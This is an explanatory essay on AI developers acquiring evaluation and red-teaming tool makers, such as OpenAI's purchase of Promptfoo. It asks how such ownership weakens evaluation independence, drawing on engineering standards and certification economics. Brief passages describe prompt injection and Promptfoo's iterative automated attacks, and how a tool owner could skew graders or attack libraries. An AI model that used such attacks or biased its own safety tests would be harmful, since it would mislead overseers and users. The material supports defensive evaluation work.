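# Developer ownership of AI evaluation tools and the independence of evaluation

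## What evaluation tools do and how developers come to own them

In an AI evaluation, people or programs give an AI system a set of tasks, then record and score what it does. Companies use evaluations to decide whether a product is ready for release, and governments and the public rely on them to judge how dangerous a new model might be. Evaluation tools are the test sets, the software that runs them, the graders that turn answers into scores, and the platforms where people read the results.

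Independent start-ups built much of that tooling. Since 2025, the developers of the leading models have bought some of these start-ups and hired away the staff of others. In March 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to buy Promptfoo, whose free software many companies use to test models from OpenAI and its competitors. Such a purchase gives a company that sells models ownership of a tool its customers use to test them. The question is whether this ownership makes evaluations less independent, and if so, how and by how much.

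### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a bank has built a customer-service assistant on a commercial language model. Before launch, the bank wants to know whether someone can trick the assistant into revealing another person's account details.

The bank's engineers first need tasks. They might write two hundred messages, some as honest customers and some as impostors. A few might contain a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in material the assistant reads, such as an uploaded letter, and meant to divert it from its job. Whoever picks the tasks decides what the test can find. If no task includes an uploaded letter, the test can't show whether the assistant would fail on one, and readers can't tell from the final score that letters were left out.

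The next part is the harness, the software that presents each task to the model, sets its tools and number of attempts, and records what it does. Harness settings can determine the result. Suppose the assistant leaks on 2% of attempts at one particular trick. If the harness runs the trick once, the chance of catching the leak is 2%, so the assistant will almost certainly pass. If it runs the trick a hundred times independently, the chance rises to 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and the same assistant will very probably fail.

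A grader then turns each recorded answer into a score. The grader may be a fixed rule, a program, a person or another language model working from written instructions. A rule that searches replies for a full account number will pass a reply that gives away the balance and the last four digits. A language model would probably catch that, but its verdicts depend on the model used and the wording of its instructions. Even a faithful copy of a grader can behave differently from the original. *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo* (OpenAI, 2026) warns customers that similarity-based scores may not match across the two systems and tells them to validate any grader they rebuild, especially one that uses a language model, before relying on it to detect a decline in performance.

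If the transcripts and scores are stored on the toolmaker's servers, the toolmaker decides who can open them, how long they are kept and whether the bank can move them elsewhere. The bank makes these decisions itself if it stores them on its own machines.

The last step is the report, which may go to the bank's managers or to a regulator. Whoever writes it chooses which runs to include, what to compare them with and how much of the method to describe. A bank that ran the test five times while fixing the assistant may give results for only the fifth run, which is fine as long as the report mentions the other four.

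One firm rarely controls all of this. The bank's engineers write the report and choose most of the tasks, while the toolmaker supplied the harness, the standard graders and perhaps a library of ready-made attacks. If the engineers use those attacks unchanged, the toolmaker has chosen those tasks for them. A tool's owner therefore mostly controls the defaults, and how much the defaults matter depends on how many users change them.

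### Ways to own a tool

Economists call it vertical integration when one firm owns two successive stages of production, as when a brewer owns pubs. An AI developer is integrated in this sense when it owns both a model and the tools that test it. A developer can come to own these tools in several ways, and what exactly it owns depends on which way it uses.

The simplest way for a developer to own evaluation tools is to build them in-house. Every large developer writes tests for its own models, and OpenAI also offered its customers a hosted evaluation product called Evals. People are unlikely to mistake such tools for an outsider's. A developer can also buy a toolmaker, which gives it the code, the product's reputation and its existing users, who may include the developer's competitors. Or it can hire the toolmaker's team without buying the company. It then gains the team's expertise, but users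 may lose the product.

A developer can also have a looser tie to an evaluation tool than full ownership. It may take a stake in a toolmaker, as Meta did in 2025 with Scale AI, a company that labels training data and tests models. Or it may pay for a benchmark, a fixed test set used to compare models, as OpenAI did with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Funding a benchmark doesn't give the developer shares, so it counts as integration only in a loose sense, but the contract can give the developer more say over that test than a minority shareholder would have.

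### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

Promptfoo began as a spare-time project by Ian Webster, who led the team that built language-model products at the chat company Discord. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* recounts that he found ordinary security scanners could not deal with prompt injection or with unauthorized promises in a model's replies to users. He and Michael D'Angelo turned the project into a company in 2024 and raised about $23 million. It had grown to 23 people when OpenAI announced on 9 March 2026 that it was buying the company.

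The first of the software's two jobs is ordinary evaluation. A user lists prompts, expected outputs and scoring criteria in a configuration file. The software runs the prompts through one or more models and scores the responses with fixed rules or automated graders. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026), users can also compare outputs across versions to check, before releasing an update, whether it has changed a system's behaviour.

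Promptfoo's other function is red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Its specialised models talk to the customer's application through its chat window or programming interface, some acting as ordinary users and others as intruders. According to The Next Web, the software logs each successful attack, analyses why it worked and uses the result to build a stronger one, repeating the process many times. The customer writes the tasks in a plain evaluation, but the toolmaker's models generate most of them in automated red-teaming, which gives the toolmaker much more influence over what the test can find.

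Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, that 130,000 were active each month, and that teams at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies relied on it. The Next Web reported much lower figures of 125,000 developers and just over 30 Fortune 500 companies, but these dated from July 2025, and the Fortune 500 figure covered only companies running the paid enterprise platform. All of these are Promptfoo's own counts. Even by the lower counts, the tool was widely used, and Promptfoo's website listed teams at Anthropic and Google, which compete with OpenAI, among its users.

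OpenAI did not disclose the price of the acquisition, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). In *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo* (2026), OpenAI said it would build the technology into Frontier, the platform it had launched a month earlier for companies that want to build and run AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves inside a company's software. Frontier is to have built-in automated security testing, along with reports that document the tests and track changes over time. Promptfoo's founders described a deeper integration, with the company's core technology going "within the model and infrastructure layers" at OpenAI.

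Both parties promised to keep the open-source project going, and the founders added that it would continue to support many providers' models. Promptfoo's MIT licence gives the promise some legal backing. It lets anyone copy, alter and redistribute the code, so OpenAI cannot take back the versions already published. Users who came to distrust OpenAI could continue from the last version they trusted. But the licence doesn't require OpenAI to keep adding new attacks or to support a competitor's model as well as its own, so users have only the founders' word that it will.

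The deal appears to have closed, though neither company seems to have published a closing date. In March, OpenAI described the closing as subject to customary conditions. By April, Promptfoo's GitHub page included the line "Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI" and a statement that the project remained open source.

### The end of OpenAI's own Evals product

Three months after the announcement, OpenAI began to retire Evals, the evaluation tool it had built itself. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI notified users on 3 June 2026, planned to make existing evaluations read-only on 31 October, and scheduled the shutdown of the dashboard and programming interface for 30 November. It also planned to retire the graders that belonged to Evals. By mid-November OpenAI listed the whole product as read-only and advised users to migrate to Promptfoo.

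In one respect the change moves control towards the customer. Evals ran on OpenAI's platform, and customers managed their evaluations and read their results in OpenAI's dashboard. A Promptfoo evaluation is a file that the customer can keep beside its own code and run on its own machines, against whichever provider's model it likes. A customer who distrusts OpenAI's handling of the results is better placed with Promptfoo than it was with Evals, even though OpenAI owns both. (The test prompts still have to reach the model, and if OpenAI hosts the model they still reach OpenAI.)

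The move also created problems for users. Customers following OpenAI's guide had to recreate each evaluation by hand and start a new run, separate from their earlier runs in Evals. Rebuilt graders may score differently, so a company that tracks its assistant's performance over the years now has a break in its data. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, described a worse risk for customers who had not moved in time. Many companies run evaluations automatically before each software release, and a badly built release process can report a pass when the test never ran. OpenAI gave almost six months' notice, which is reasonable for a software product. Still, customers who run their tests on another company's platform can lose them if the owner decides to shut it down, for reasons unrelated to how well the tests work.

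### Other toolmakers and other buyers

OpenAI made a similar move before Promptfoo, in April 2025, when it hired the founders of Context.ai, a start-up that made evaluation and analytics software. McKay reported in *OpenAI Acqui-hires Context.ai Team to Boost Model Evaluation Efforts* that the start-up had raised $3.5 million, and that its founders would wind down their existing products and work on model evaluation tools at OpenAI. Neither side disclosed the terms.

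Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did something similar that August with Humanloop, a London company whose platform let businesses test and compare language models. It hired the three founders and most of the engineers and researchers. *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team* (Bowden, 2025) described Humanloop as "effectively acquired", but City AM's *US giant Anthropic poaches British AI firm founders in OpenAI rivalry* reported that Anthropic had confirmed it bought neither the company nor its intellectual property. Humanloop had already told its clients in July that the platform would shut. In both cases the developer gained people who knew how to build evaluations, and the market lost a product that no model developer had owned. Neither developer acquired a shared tool, so the conflict that Promptfoo's users face did not arise.

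OpenAI's other confirmed purchase is Statsig. *Statsig and OpenAI*, a post by Statsig investor Sequoia Capital, describes it as a company for "product experimentation". Product experimentation software shows different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. It is an evaluation tool in a broad sense, but few people would cite its output as evidence that a model is safe.

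Many toolmakers have gone to companies that don't develop models. A personal blog post, *everyone bought ai observability nobody owns agent behavior*, lists eight evaluation and monitoring companies that changed hands in fourteen months. Only three went to model developers (Humanloop, Statsig and Promptfoo), and Humanloop was not strictly a sale. The others went to firms such as Cisco, the network-equipment maker, and ClickHouse, a database company that bought Langfuse, an open-source monitoring tool that already ran on its database. The market is therefore consolidating beyond purchases by model developers, and not every sale should be counted as a loss of independence.

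The sale of Haize Labs is a useful comparison. Haize, which Leonard Tang started in 2024, sold red-teaming and evaluation tools. Its clients included Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable models, according to BetaKit's *Beacon buys New York's Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (2026). In September 2026, Beacon Software bought Haize. Beacon is a Toronto holding company with 45 software businesses that serve customers "from campgrounds to construction companies", according to Dina's *Beacon buys Haize Labs to stop its AI agents going wrong* (2026). Haize's staff became Beacon's applied research group.

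Beacon does not sell a frontier model, so it has no reason to want one developer's model to score well. It deploys AI, and would presumably prefer that its own testers find a fault before a campground does. But Beacon is not neutral in every respect, because the Haize team will now help build the AI systems whose reliability it understands best. The sale may also reduce outside testing of frontier models, if a team that used to do that work now spends its time on Beacon's software.

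CrowdStrike, a security company, has a different interest. In November 2026 it agreed to buy Fiddler, which monitors agents, and Dreadnode, whose platform tests models and agents with more than 100 known attack methods, much as Promptfoo does. The reported prices were $400 million for Fiddler and $95 million for Dreadnode (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*). CrowdStrike sells protection against the weaknesses that such tools uncover, so if its commercial interest biases the results, it should bias them towards finding too many faults. A model developer has the opposite interest, at least when its own models are tested.

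### Customers' tests and public safety claims

Nearly all these tools serve companies that test their own applications, and these customers have some protection against a biased owner. A bank, for example, wants a harsh test because it will bear the cost of any leak the test misses. It can add tasks, read the transcripts, swap the grader or run a second tool. A biased owner would therefore have to skew results in ways that customers seldom check, such as leaving a type of attack out of the library or making the default grader lenient. That could do real damage, but a customer who suspected it could find it.

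Public safety claims are different because readers usually cannot repeat the tests behind them. When a developer reports that its new model will not help somebody build a weapon, readers may have no access to the tasks, and they have no access to the model before release. The developer also has an obvious stake in the result. Much of this work is first-party evaluation, in which a developer tests its own model with tools it built for the purpose. It would raise the same worry even if OpenAI had no connection to Promptfoo.

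Developers have turned to outsiders partly for this reason. Third-party evaluation, by an organisation that neither makes nor buys the model, is growing at OpenAI and Anthropic, though *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported many doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. These evaluators work in a secure environment at OpenAI and depend on the company for access to what they evaluate.

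OpenAI's plans for Frontier could bring the two settings closer together. OpenAI has said that the platform's built-in reports will help companies meet "governance, risk, and compliance expectations". A company may then show an auditor or a regulator the results of a test it ran for its own engineers, as evidence that an agent built on OpenAI's platform behaves properly. OpenAI's software would have run the test and kept the record, and the auditor, unlike the engineers, would see only the report.

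## What independence means when the evaluator uses someone else's tools

OpenAI owns none of the four organisations that examine its models from inside the company, but they work on its machines and see what it lets them see. A bank that runs Promptfoo on its own computers is in nearly the opposite position. It controls the machines and the results, but a company that sells models owns the test software. Depending on how "independent" is defined, both of these evaluations could qualify, or neither.

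An evaluation is independent of a party with a stake in the score to the extent that the party cannot push the tasks, the scoring or the published findings towards the result it wants. A test is therefore less independent of a developer that could bias it, even if the developer never does so. The test would then be as good as an outsider's, but people who read the result usually can't tell whether the developer biased it.

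### Independence, accuracy, competence and access

An independent test can be inaccurate even when there is no commercial reason to favour any model. In July 2025, an international network of government AI institutes tested AI agents in several languages, using language models as graders. None of the institutes sold the models they tested. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automated graders disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the grading model. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

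Competence is the skill to find faults, and access is how much of the model and its surroundings the evaluator may examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) rates outside assessment of AI companies on nine dimensions, and lists access, rigour and independence separately. Developers may bring in an outsider for skill alone. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes the practices of leading developers, lists extra expertise and independence of method as separate benefits of outside assessment.

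These qualities can conflict. Suppose a model has twenty serious faults. An outside tester with limited access finds twelve and publishes them all, while the developer's own team finds eighteen. If the developer publishes more than two-thirds of what its team found, the public learns about more faults from the developer than from the outsider. But the public can't see what share the developer published. The outsider's skill is easier to check, because someone can give the tester a model with known faults and count how many the tester finds.

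### Shared tools in software engineering

Software engineers had to deal with shared tools long before AI companies did. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has a standard, number 1012, for checking that software meets its requirements and does what its users need. In an annex to the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005) divided the independence of the people who do this checking into three parts. (The annex is explanatory and not binding. The current edition, from IEEE (2025), covers hardware and whole systems too.)

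Technical independence means the checkers did not help develop the software and form their own understanding of the problem it is supposed to solve. Managerial independence means a separate organisation is responsible for the checking. It chooses which parts to test, how and when, and can report its findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence means the developers do not control the checkers' budget, so they cannot withhold money from a test that might produce unwelcome results.

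An organisation can have some of these and lack others. The annex describes five common forms:

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
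| Internal | The developer's staff, preferably people who did not write the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's staff, who mainly check that colleagues followed procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Regulations generally require the classical form when a software failure could kill people. IEEE's table uses "embedded" for the developer's own employees, but the embedded evaluators that AI companies now host come from outside and are much closer to IEEE's integrated form.

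Under technical independence, the checkers should use or develop their own test and analysis tools, separate from the developer's. IEEE allowed exceptions for general computing tools such as compilers, which turn a programmer's code into something a machine can run, and for simulations that would cost too much to build twice. Checkers who share a tool with the developer have to test it first to make sure it has no errors that would hide errors in the software. Off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use are exempt from this test, though the checkers should still verify the data they put into them.

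Separate tools are useful because people who share a tool also share its blind spots. NASA found problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well after both had entered operation, even though some of its best engineers had worked on them. It credits new tools and new perspectives with revealing such problems. Even when everyone is honest, a developer's tool may miss a fault because the people who wrote the tool made the same mistaken assumption as the people who built the product.

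The exemption for well-used tools is harder to justify in AI evaluation. Promptfoo would seem to qualify because it has many users, but its new owner, OpenAI, has an interest in how its own models score, whereas a compiler's maker seldom cares which company's program passes a safety test. A good record under the old owner is also weak evidence about attacks or graders that the new owner adds later. Testing each new version of such a tool before relying on it would be safer, at least where the result will support a public claim.

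### Who the inspector works for

ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for organisations that inspect products and installations, bases independence on who employs the inspector. Its 2012 edition defines three types of inspection body. A Type A body is independent of everyone involved with the item, and may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain what it inspects. A Type B body is a separate unit of an organisation that does some of those things, and it inspects only for that organisation. A Type C body also belongs to such an organisation, but it need not be a separate unit and may inspect for outside customers. Even in a Type C body, the person who made an item normally may not inspect it.

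A developer's in-house safety team would resemble Type B if the company kept it apart from the product teams. A developer that tested other companies' systems for a fee would resemble Type C. Promptfoo's position inside OpenAI differs from Type C because OpenAI supplies the equipment and the customer inspects. The bank in the earlier example is an in-house inspector using its own supplier's equipment. Describing that arrangement requires distinguishing control of the test from control of the equipment.

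### Design authority and infrastructure authority

Adan and colleagues make that separation in a framework they call PAAI, for Power, Access, Adequacy and Independence. They divide power into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, which tasks to use and how to score them. Infrastructure authority is control of the resources the test needs, including computing power, data, funding and access to the model. They say an evaluator has this authority if no provider can withdraw those resources at will during the funded period. A charitable grant therefore counts as the evaluator's own, while free credits from a cloud company count only in part.

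They also distinguish two levels of design authority. Someone with framework authority sets the rules, such as what counts as harm and which graders to use. Someone with content authority contributes tasks or data under others' rules. Evaluation tools fall on both sides of the main division. Software for running and scoring tests is infrastructure, but choosing a grader is a design decision, so an evaluator who accepts a tool's default grader also gives up some design authority.

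The researchers applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Three of them separately coded every project using public documents, then settled their disagreements. In six of the projects, African teams led the design and ran models. The two teams that also controlled their infrastructure rated high on independence. The other four had authority over design but not infrastructure, and all rated partial. Three of these four depended on outside infrastructure, and the fourth, the South African company Lelapa AI, used free Microsoft credits that Microsoft could withdraw.

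The remaining projects are at the lower end of the range. Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in two international exercises whose leaders controlled the infrastructure, and it had minimal independence in one and none on record in the other. Two studies had no African author in a design or analysis role, so there was no African evaluator to rate. Two more were reviews of benchmarks or published research and did not involve running any models.

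The pattern is weaker evidence than "never" suggests. It comes from six projects, and the researchers define independence partly as the ability to run and repeat a test. An evaluator that can't rerun its tests could therefore hardly have rated high on independence. The researchers acknowledge that their definitions build in some of the link.

Poverty is also only part of the explanation. One of the two highly rated teams, based at South African universities, had no outside funding and used its own computers and some paid cloud services. Adan and colleagues coded the roles of ten institutes, most of them from rich countries, in three joint testing exercises by the government network. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Canada, like Kenya, has no recorded model runs in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing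 for the July 2025 exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform, with its own scoring rules. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role.

### From scarce resources to an interested owner

Most of these teams had to borrow something they needed. A company that tests OpenAI's models with OpenAI's software may already have everything it needs, so the finding only partly applies.

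The argument applies best when a tool's owner can withdraw access to it. Uhura, a benchmark from one of the African projects, depended on such access. Its team tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic through the companies' online services, with free credits from OpenAI, and several of its co-authors worked for OpenAI. The team published its own findings, but the companies could have ended its access. A developer whose model is being tested has a stronger motive to do this than a cloud provider with no model in the test. Even without a threat, researchers may avoid findings that could lead a developer to deny them access in the future.

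The finding does not apply well to software that people can copy. Someone who runs Promptfoo on their own computers keeps control of that part of the infrastructure, whatever OpenAI does later. They still need access to the model, which OpenAI controls unless users can download it.

Ownership by the tested party also creates a problem that plentiful access to the tools does not solve. A processor gives the same answer to a calculation whoever paid for it, but a grader depends on its builders' judgement about what counts as a failure, and an attack library depends on its builders' judgement about which attacks are worth trying. If the builders want the model to pass, that can bias the evaluation however much access the evaluator has.

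PAAI's ratings do not show whether the tester has a stake in the score. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation and the other highly rated team, trained the speech-recognition models that it evaluated. It earned its rating because it controlled the design, execution and publication of the study. By the same rules, OpenAI would rate high when it tests its own model with its own software on computers it controls. That rating is reasonable if the question is whether a supplier can stop the work. Adan and colleagues recognise that the ratings leave out the tester's stake, and say that independence from the developer "matters additionally" when the evaluator and the developer are different organisations.

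### The conditions in AEF-1

*AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard for outside evaluators, deals with the developer's influence more directly. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of such evaluators, published it on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist, and says Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), other founding members include METR, RAND and SecureBio, and the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

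Many of its conditions concern whether the evaluator can do the job. As Adan and colleagues summarise them, the evaluator must at least be free to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally should have access to its internal workings. It needs enough computing power to repeat and vary its tests, and enough time to be thorough. It must also control the scope, the methods and how the results are presented, and be open about its methods. None of the eight African projects that the researchers could assess against these conditions documented all of them, and the researchers doubt that many academic evaluations anywhere would.

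Other conditions concern conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes the central one: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is the company whose AI is being tested. Evaluators must also disclose potential conflicts, including any equity that a competitor of the provider holds in them. One checklist question is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the provider or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman thinks these rules leave large loopholes.

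The condition on control protects the evaluator as an organisation but largely leaves the choice of tools to the evaluator. An outside group could use Promptfoo to test an OpenAI model without OpenAI having any control over the group. The requirement that evaluators control their own methods is more relevant to tools. A group that freely chose Promptfoo would seem to meet it, but a group that had to use Promptfoo to get access to the model would not.

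### Four ways to divide the work

A university group that runs a developer's open-source tool on its own computers to test that developer's model has managerial and financial independence in IEEE's sense, but it lacks technical independence in its tools. It can recover much of this by testing the tool. For example, it might build two assistants with the same known weakness, one on the developer's model and one on a competitor's, and check whether the tool catches the weakness equally often in both. It can also read the code, stay on a version it has checked and replace the grader. But if the tool gets its attacks from a model on the developer's servers, the group can't inspect that part in the same way. A careful group can make its evaluation highly independent, but a group that accepts every default lets the developer design most of its test.

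A developer's staff might run a respected test set and harness from an independent laboratory and publish the score. This is still first-party evaluation, even if the tool is excellent, because the staff choose which version of the model to test, how many attempts to allow and whether to publish the result.

PAAI would call this arrangement execution without design, the same label it would give the European AI Office, which in the July 2025 exercise ran cybersecurity tests that other institutes had designed. The shared label hides the most important difference between the two, which is that the AI Office had no model to sell. Of the four arrangements, this one gives the developer the most control, but readers may think the opposite because the tool carries an outsider's name.

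An outsider working on the developer's hardware, as embedded evaluators do, has a different weakness, which is that the developer can end the work by ending access. This is true even if the outsider has its own budget, chooses its own questions and writes its own conclusions. Under PAAI, its independence could be partial at best. But it may see things that no outsider could examine over the internet, such as the model's internal workings or the developer's monitoring systems. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, calls for embedded evaluators to have the same systems, data and tools as senior employees who do comparable work.

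That is a sensible trade when the question can't be answered from outside. The evaluator should still check the tools it borrows, much as IEEE advised. For example, if it has to search the developer's activity logs with the developer's software, it can first have a known event added to the logs and see whether the search finds it.

In the last arrangement, an evaluator uses a tool owned by a rival of the tested company, as when a bank uses OpenAI's Promptfoo to test an assistant built on Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI would benefit if Claude did badly. AEF-1's condition on control names only the company under test, and its disclosure rule for competitors concerns stakes in the evaluator, so neither clearly covers a rival's ownership of the tool. Two American heart associations have a broader rule for the people who write their guidelines. Bak-Coleman notes that they count a tie to the maker of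 a competing drug or device as a relevant conflict. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

If a bank only wants to find leaks, bias in a rival's tool does fairly little harm. The tool may raise false alarms, which waste the engineers' time, but the rival has little reason to make it overlook real faults in Claude. The danger is greater when the bank uses the tool to choose between suppliers. Suppose an OpenAI model and a Claude model each fail 10% of the tasks, but a biased grader reports 8% for OpenAI's model and 12% for Claude. Claude then appears to fail 50% more often than an equally safe model. Each score is off by only two percentage points, so the bank could easily miss the bias if it checked either model alone.

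## What economic theory says about certifiers and sellers who test themselves

A developer that could bias a test won't necessarily do so. It might lose more if customers caught it than it gained in sales, or buyers might ignore whatever it publishes. Economists have long studied markets in which sellers know more about their products than buyers do, including the role of certification intermediaries, which inspect a seller's product and report on its quality to buyers. Their models are very simple and weren't designed with AI in mind, but they help explain when buyers can trust a seller's own test and why an outsider's test can also be unreliable.

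### Why a seller might publish bad results

Suppose five developers have each tested a model, and the scores are 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 out of 100. Buyers know the five scores but not which developer has which. If all five developers stay silent, buyers assume each model scores 50, the average. The developers with 90 and 70 lose from that, so they publish. Buyers then know the unpublished scores are 50, 30 and 10, which average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. That leaves an average of 20, so the developer with 30 publishes. Only the developer with 10 stays silent, and buyers can work out its score anyway.

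Economists call this process unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that it works even for a monopolist. In its example, a seller of closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples can't lie about the number inside but can be vague. If the seller labels a box "at least six", buyers infer that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have written "at least seven" and charged more. Buyers assume the lowest number the label allows and treat an unlabelled box as empty, so the seller can't do better than to give the exact number. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may hide any of them.

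If AI markets worked like this, it would hardly matter who owned the test. A developer could build it, run it in private and choose what to publish, and buyers would still learn the truth. This is the best theoretical case for letting sellers test themselves. It requires that buyers can check what the seller publishes, know that the seller has a result, and treat a decision not to publish as a sign that the result is bad.

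Readers usually can't check public safety claims. Grossman suggested warranties for cases where quality is hard to verify. Car buyers can't easily judge how well a car is built, but they notice when it breaks down, so a seller who won't offer full cover reveals doubts about the car's quality. An AI developer could likewise promise to compensate a bank for every account the developer's model leaked. A warranty would work less well for a disaster that cost more than the developer could pay, or for harm to people who never bought the model.

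When these disclosure models are applied to AI, their weakest premise is probably that buyers know a result exists. In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. In Milgrom's, they can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." But AI customers usually can't tell which tests a developer ran before release.

Suppose buyers think there is only an even chance that any developer has tested its model, and that untested models would score 50 on average. If the developers whose models scored 30 and 10 stay silent, they make up a fifth of all developers and their scores average 20. Buyers then estimate a silent developer's score at (0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 20) ÷ 0.7, or about 41. The developer with a score of 50 still publishes, but those with 30 and 10 are better off silent. Buyers therefore treat a model that scored 10 as if it had scored about 41.

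Owning the tool makes this secrecy easier, because no outsider needs to know that a test took place. But a developer can also download someone else's open-source tool and run it in private, so hidden tests stop unravelling no matter who owns the tool.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. In that case the salesman reports the most favourable results, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst result reported. A developer, for example, might run 200 tests and put the best ten in its launch announcement. A reader who knows there were 200 can allow for the selection, but one who thinks there were only ten will overrate the model.

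Real buyers are often less suspicious than these models require. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews many markets in which sellers withheld information about quality. Before American law required nutrition labels, many makers of fattier salad dressings left the fat content off the bottle, although they could have printed it cheaply and credibly. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly once the law required disclosure. Only about half of health maintenance organizations, a type of American health insurer, voluntarily disclosed their quality through a national body. Some gave that body their data but told it not to publish the results under their names.

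Compulsory disclosure can discourage testing. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that must publish all its findings and might therefore run fewer studies of side effects. An AI developer under the same rule could avoid publishing bad results by not running the tests that might produce them.

### An honest certifier that reveals almost nothing

Having an outsider run the test may not solve the problem of hidden results. Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) shows that even an honest outsider may have little reason to inform buyers. In its model, a monopoly certifier can discover a product's quality and chooses what to reveal. The certifier's most profitable policy is to reveal only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

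Suppose, for example, that products are worth anything from $0 to $100 to buyers, with every value equally likely, and nothing to their sellers if unsold. The certifier charges $50 for a certificate that says only "certified". Buyers treat uncertified products as worthless, so every seller pays. Certified products are therefore worth $50 on average, and each sells for that price. The certifier keeps the whole $50, and buyers learn nothing about any product.

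Publishing the exact value would earn the certifier less if it had to charge every seller the same fee. In the model in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004), the best single fee would be $25 if testing cost nothing. Only sellers with products worth more than $50 would pay it, so the certifier would average $12.50 per seller, a quarter of what it earns by revealing nothing.

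*On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a certifier can make the maximum profit with full disclosure if it charges more for better certificates. With a flat fee, it needs vaguer certificates to earn as much, since a seller with a poor product won't pay for proof that the product is poor. Regulators have favoured flat fees because a certifier that earns more from good grades is tempted to inflate them. But according to Pollrich and Strausz, restricting a profit-maximising certifier to flat fees makes the market less transparent.

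In the example every product is worth something. If some products did more harm than good, the certifier would gain by keeping them out, because they would lower what buyers pay for a certified product. This explains the minimal standard, which gives buyers some protection from the worst products but doesn't let them tell an excellent one from one that barely passed. Such certificates are common. Harbaugh and Rasmusen note in *Coarse Grades* that pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing company, typically keep exact test results confidential. America's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use.

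Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Suppose a second certifier enters the example and charges $10 to publish a product's exact value. The seller of a $90 product, who kept nothing before, now switches and keeps $80. This lowers the average value of the products that still carry the vague certificate, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to switch too.

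Competition also lets sellers shop for good results. Suppose two honest testers are each equally likely to score a model five points too high or five points too low. If a developer hires both and publishes only the better score, that score will be too high three times out of four, and 2.5 points too high on average. The published scores are therefore biased even though neither tester is. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) describes a certifier that gives a seller this kind of choice by charging one fee to run the test and another to disclose the score. The seller sees the score before deciding whether to pay the second fee.

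Lizzeri's model assumes that quality is fixed before the certifier arrives. This is the premise that fits AI worst, because developers can repair an AI model after a bad result. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that British and American government testers found safety problems before release, which the developers then addressed. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) let the seller choose its quality. The certifier then improves both buyers' information and the product, though quality stays lower than it would be if buyers were fully informed.

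The result also depends on what buyers care about. Quesada and Peyrache, in *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission*, derive it for risk-neutral buyers, who care only about average quality. A hospital worried about the worst case might pay more for a model with a detailed report, which would give the certifier a reason to produce one. AI evaluators therefore probably have more reason to inform buyers than Lizzeri's certifier does. But buyers may still learn less if a test moves from a developer that publishes its scores to a separate company that sells only a pass mark.

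### When a certifier is better off honest

Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Opacity and Honest Certification*, point out that an uninformative certificate has one advantage, which is that sellers have no reason to bribe the certifier, as they would if it reported quality in detail. Economists call the result of such bribery capture, meaning that the certifier bends its judgement towards the interests of the party it certifies.

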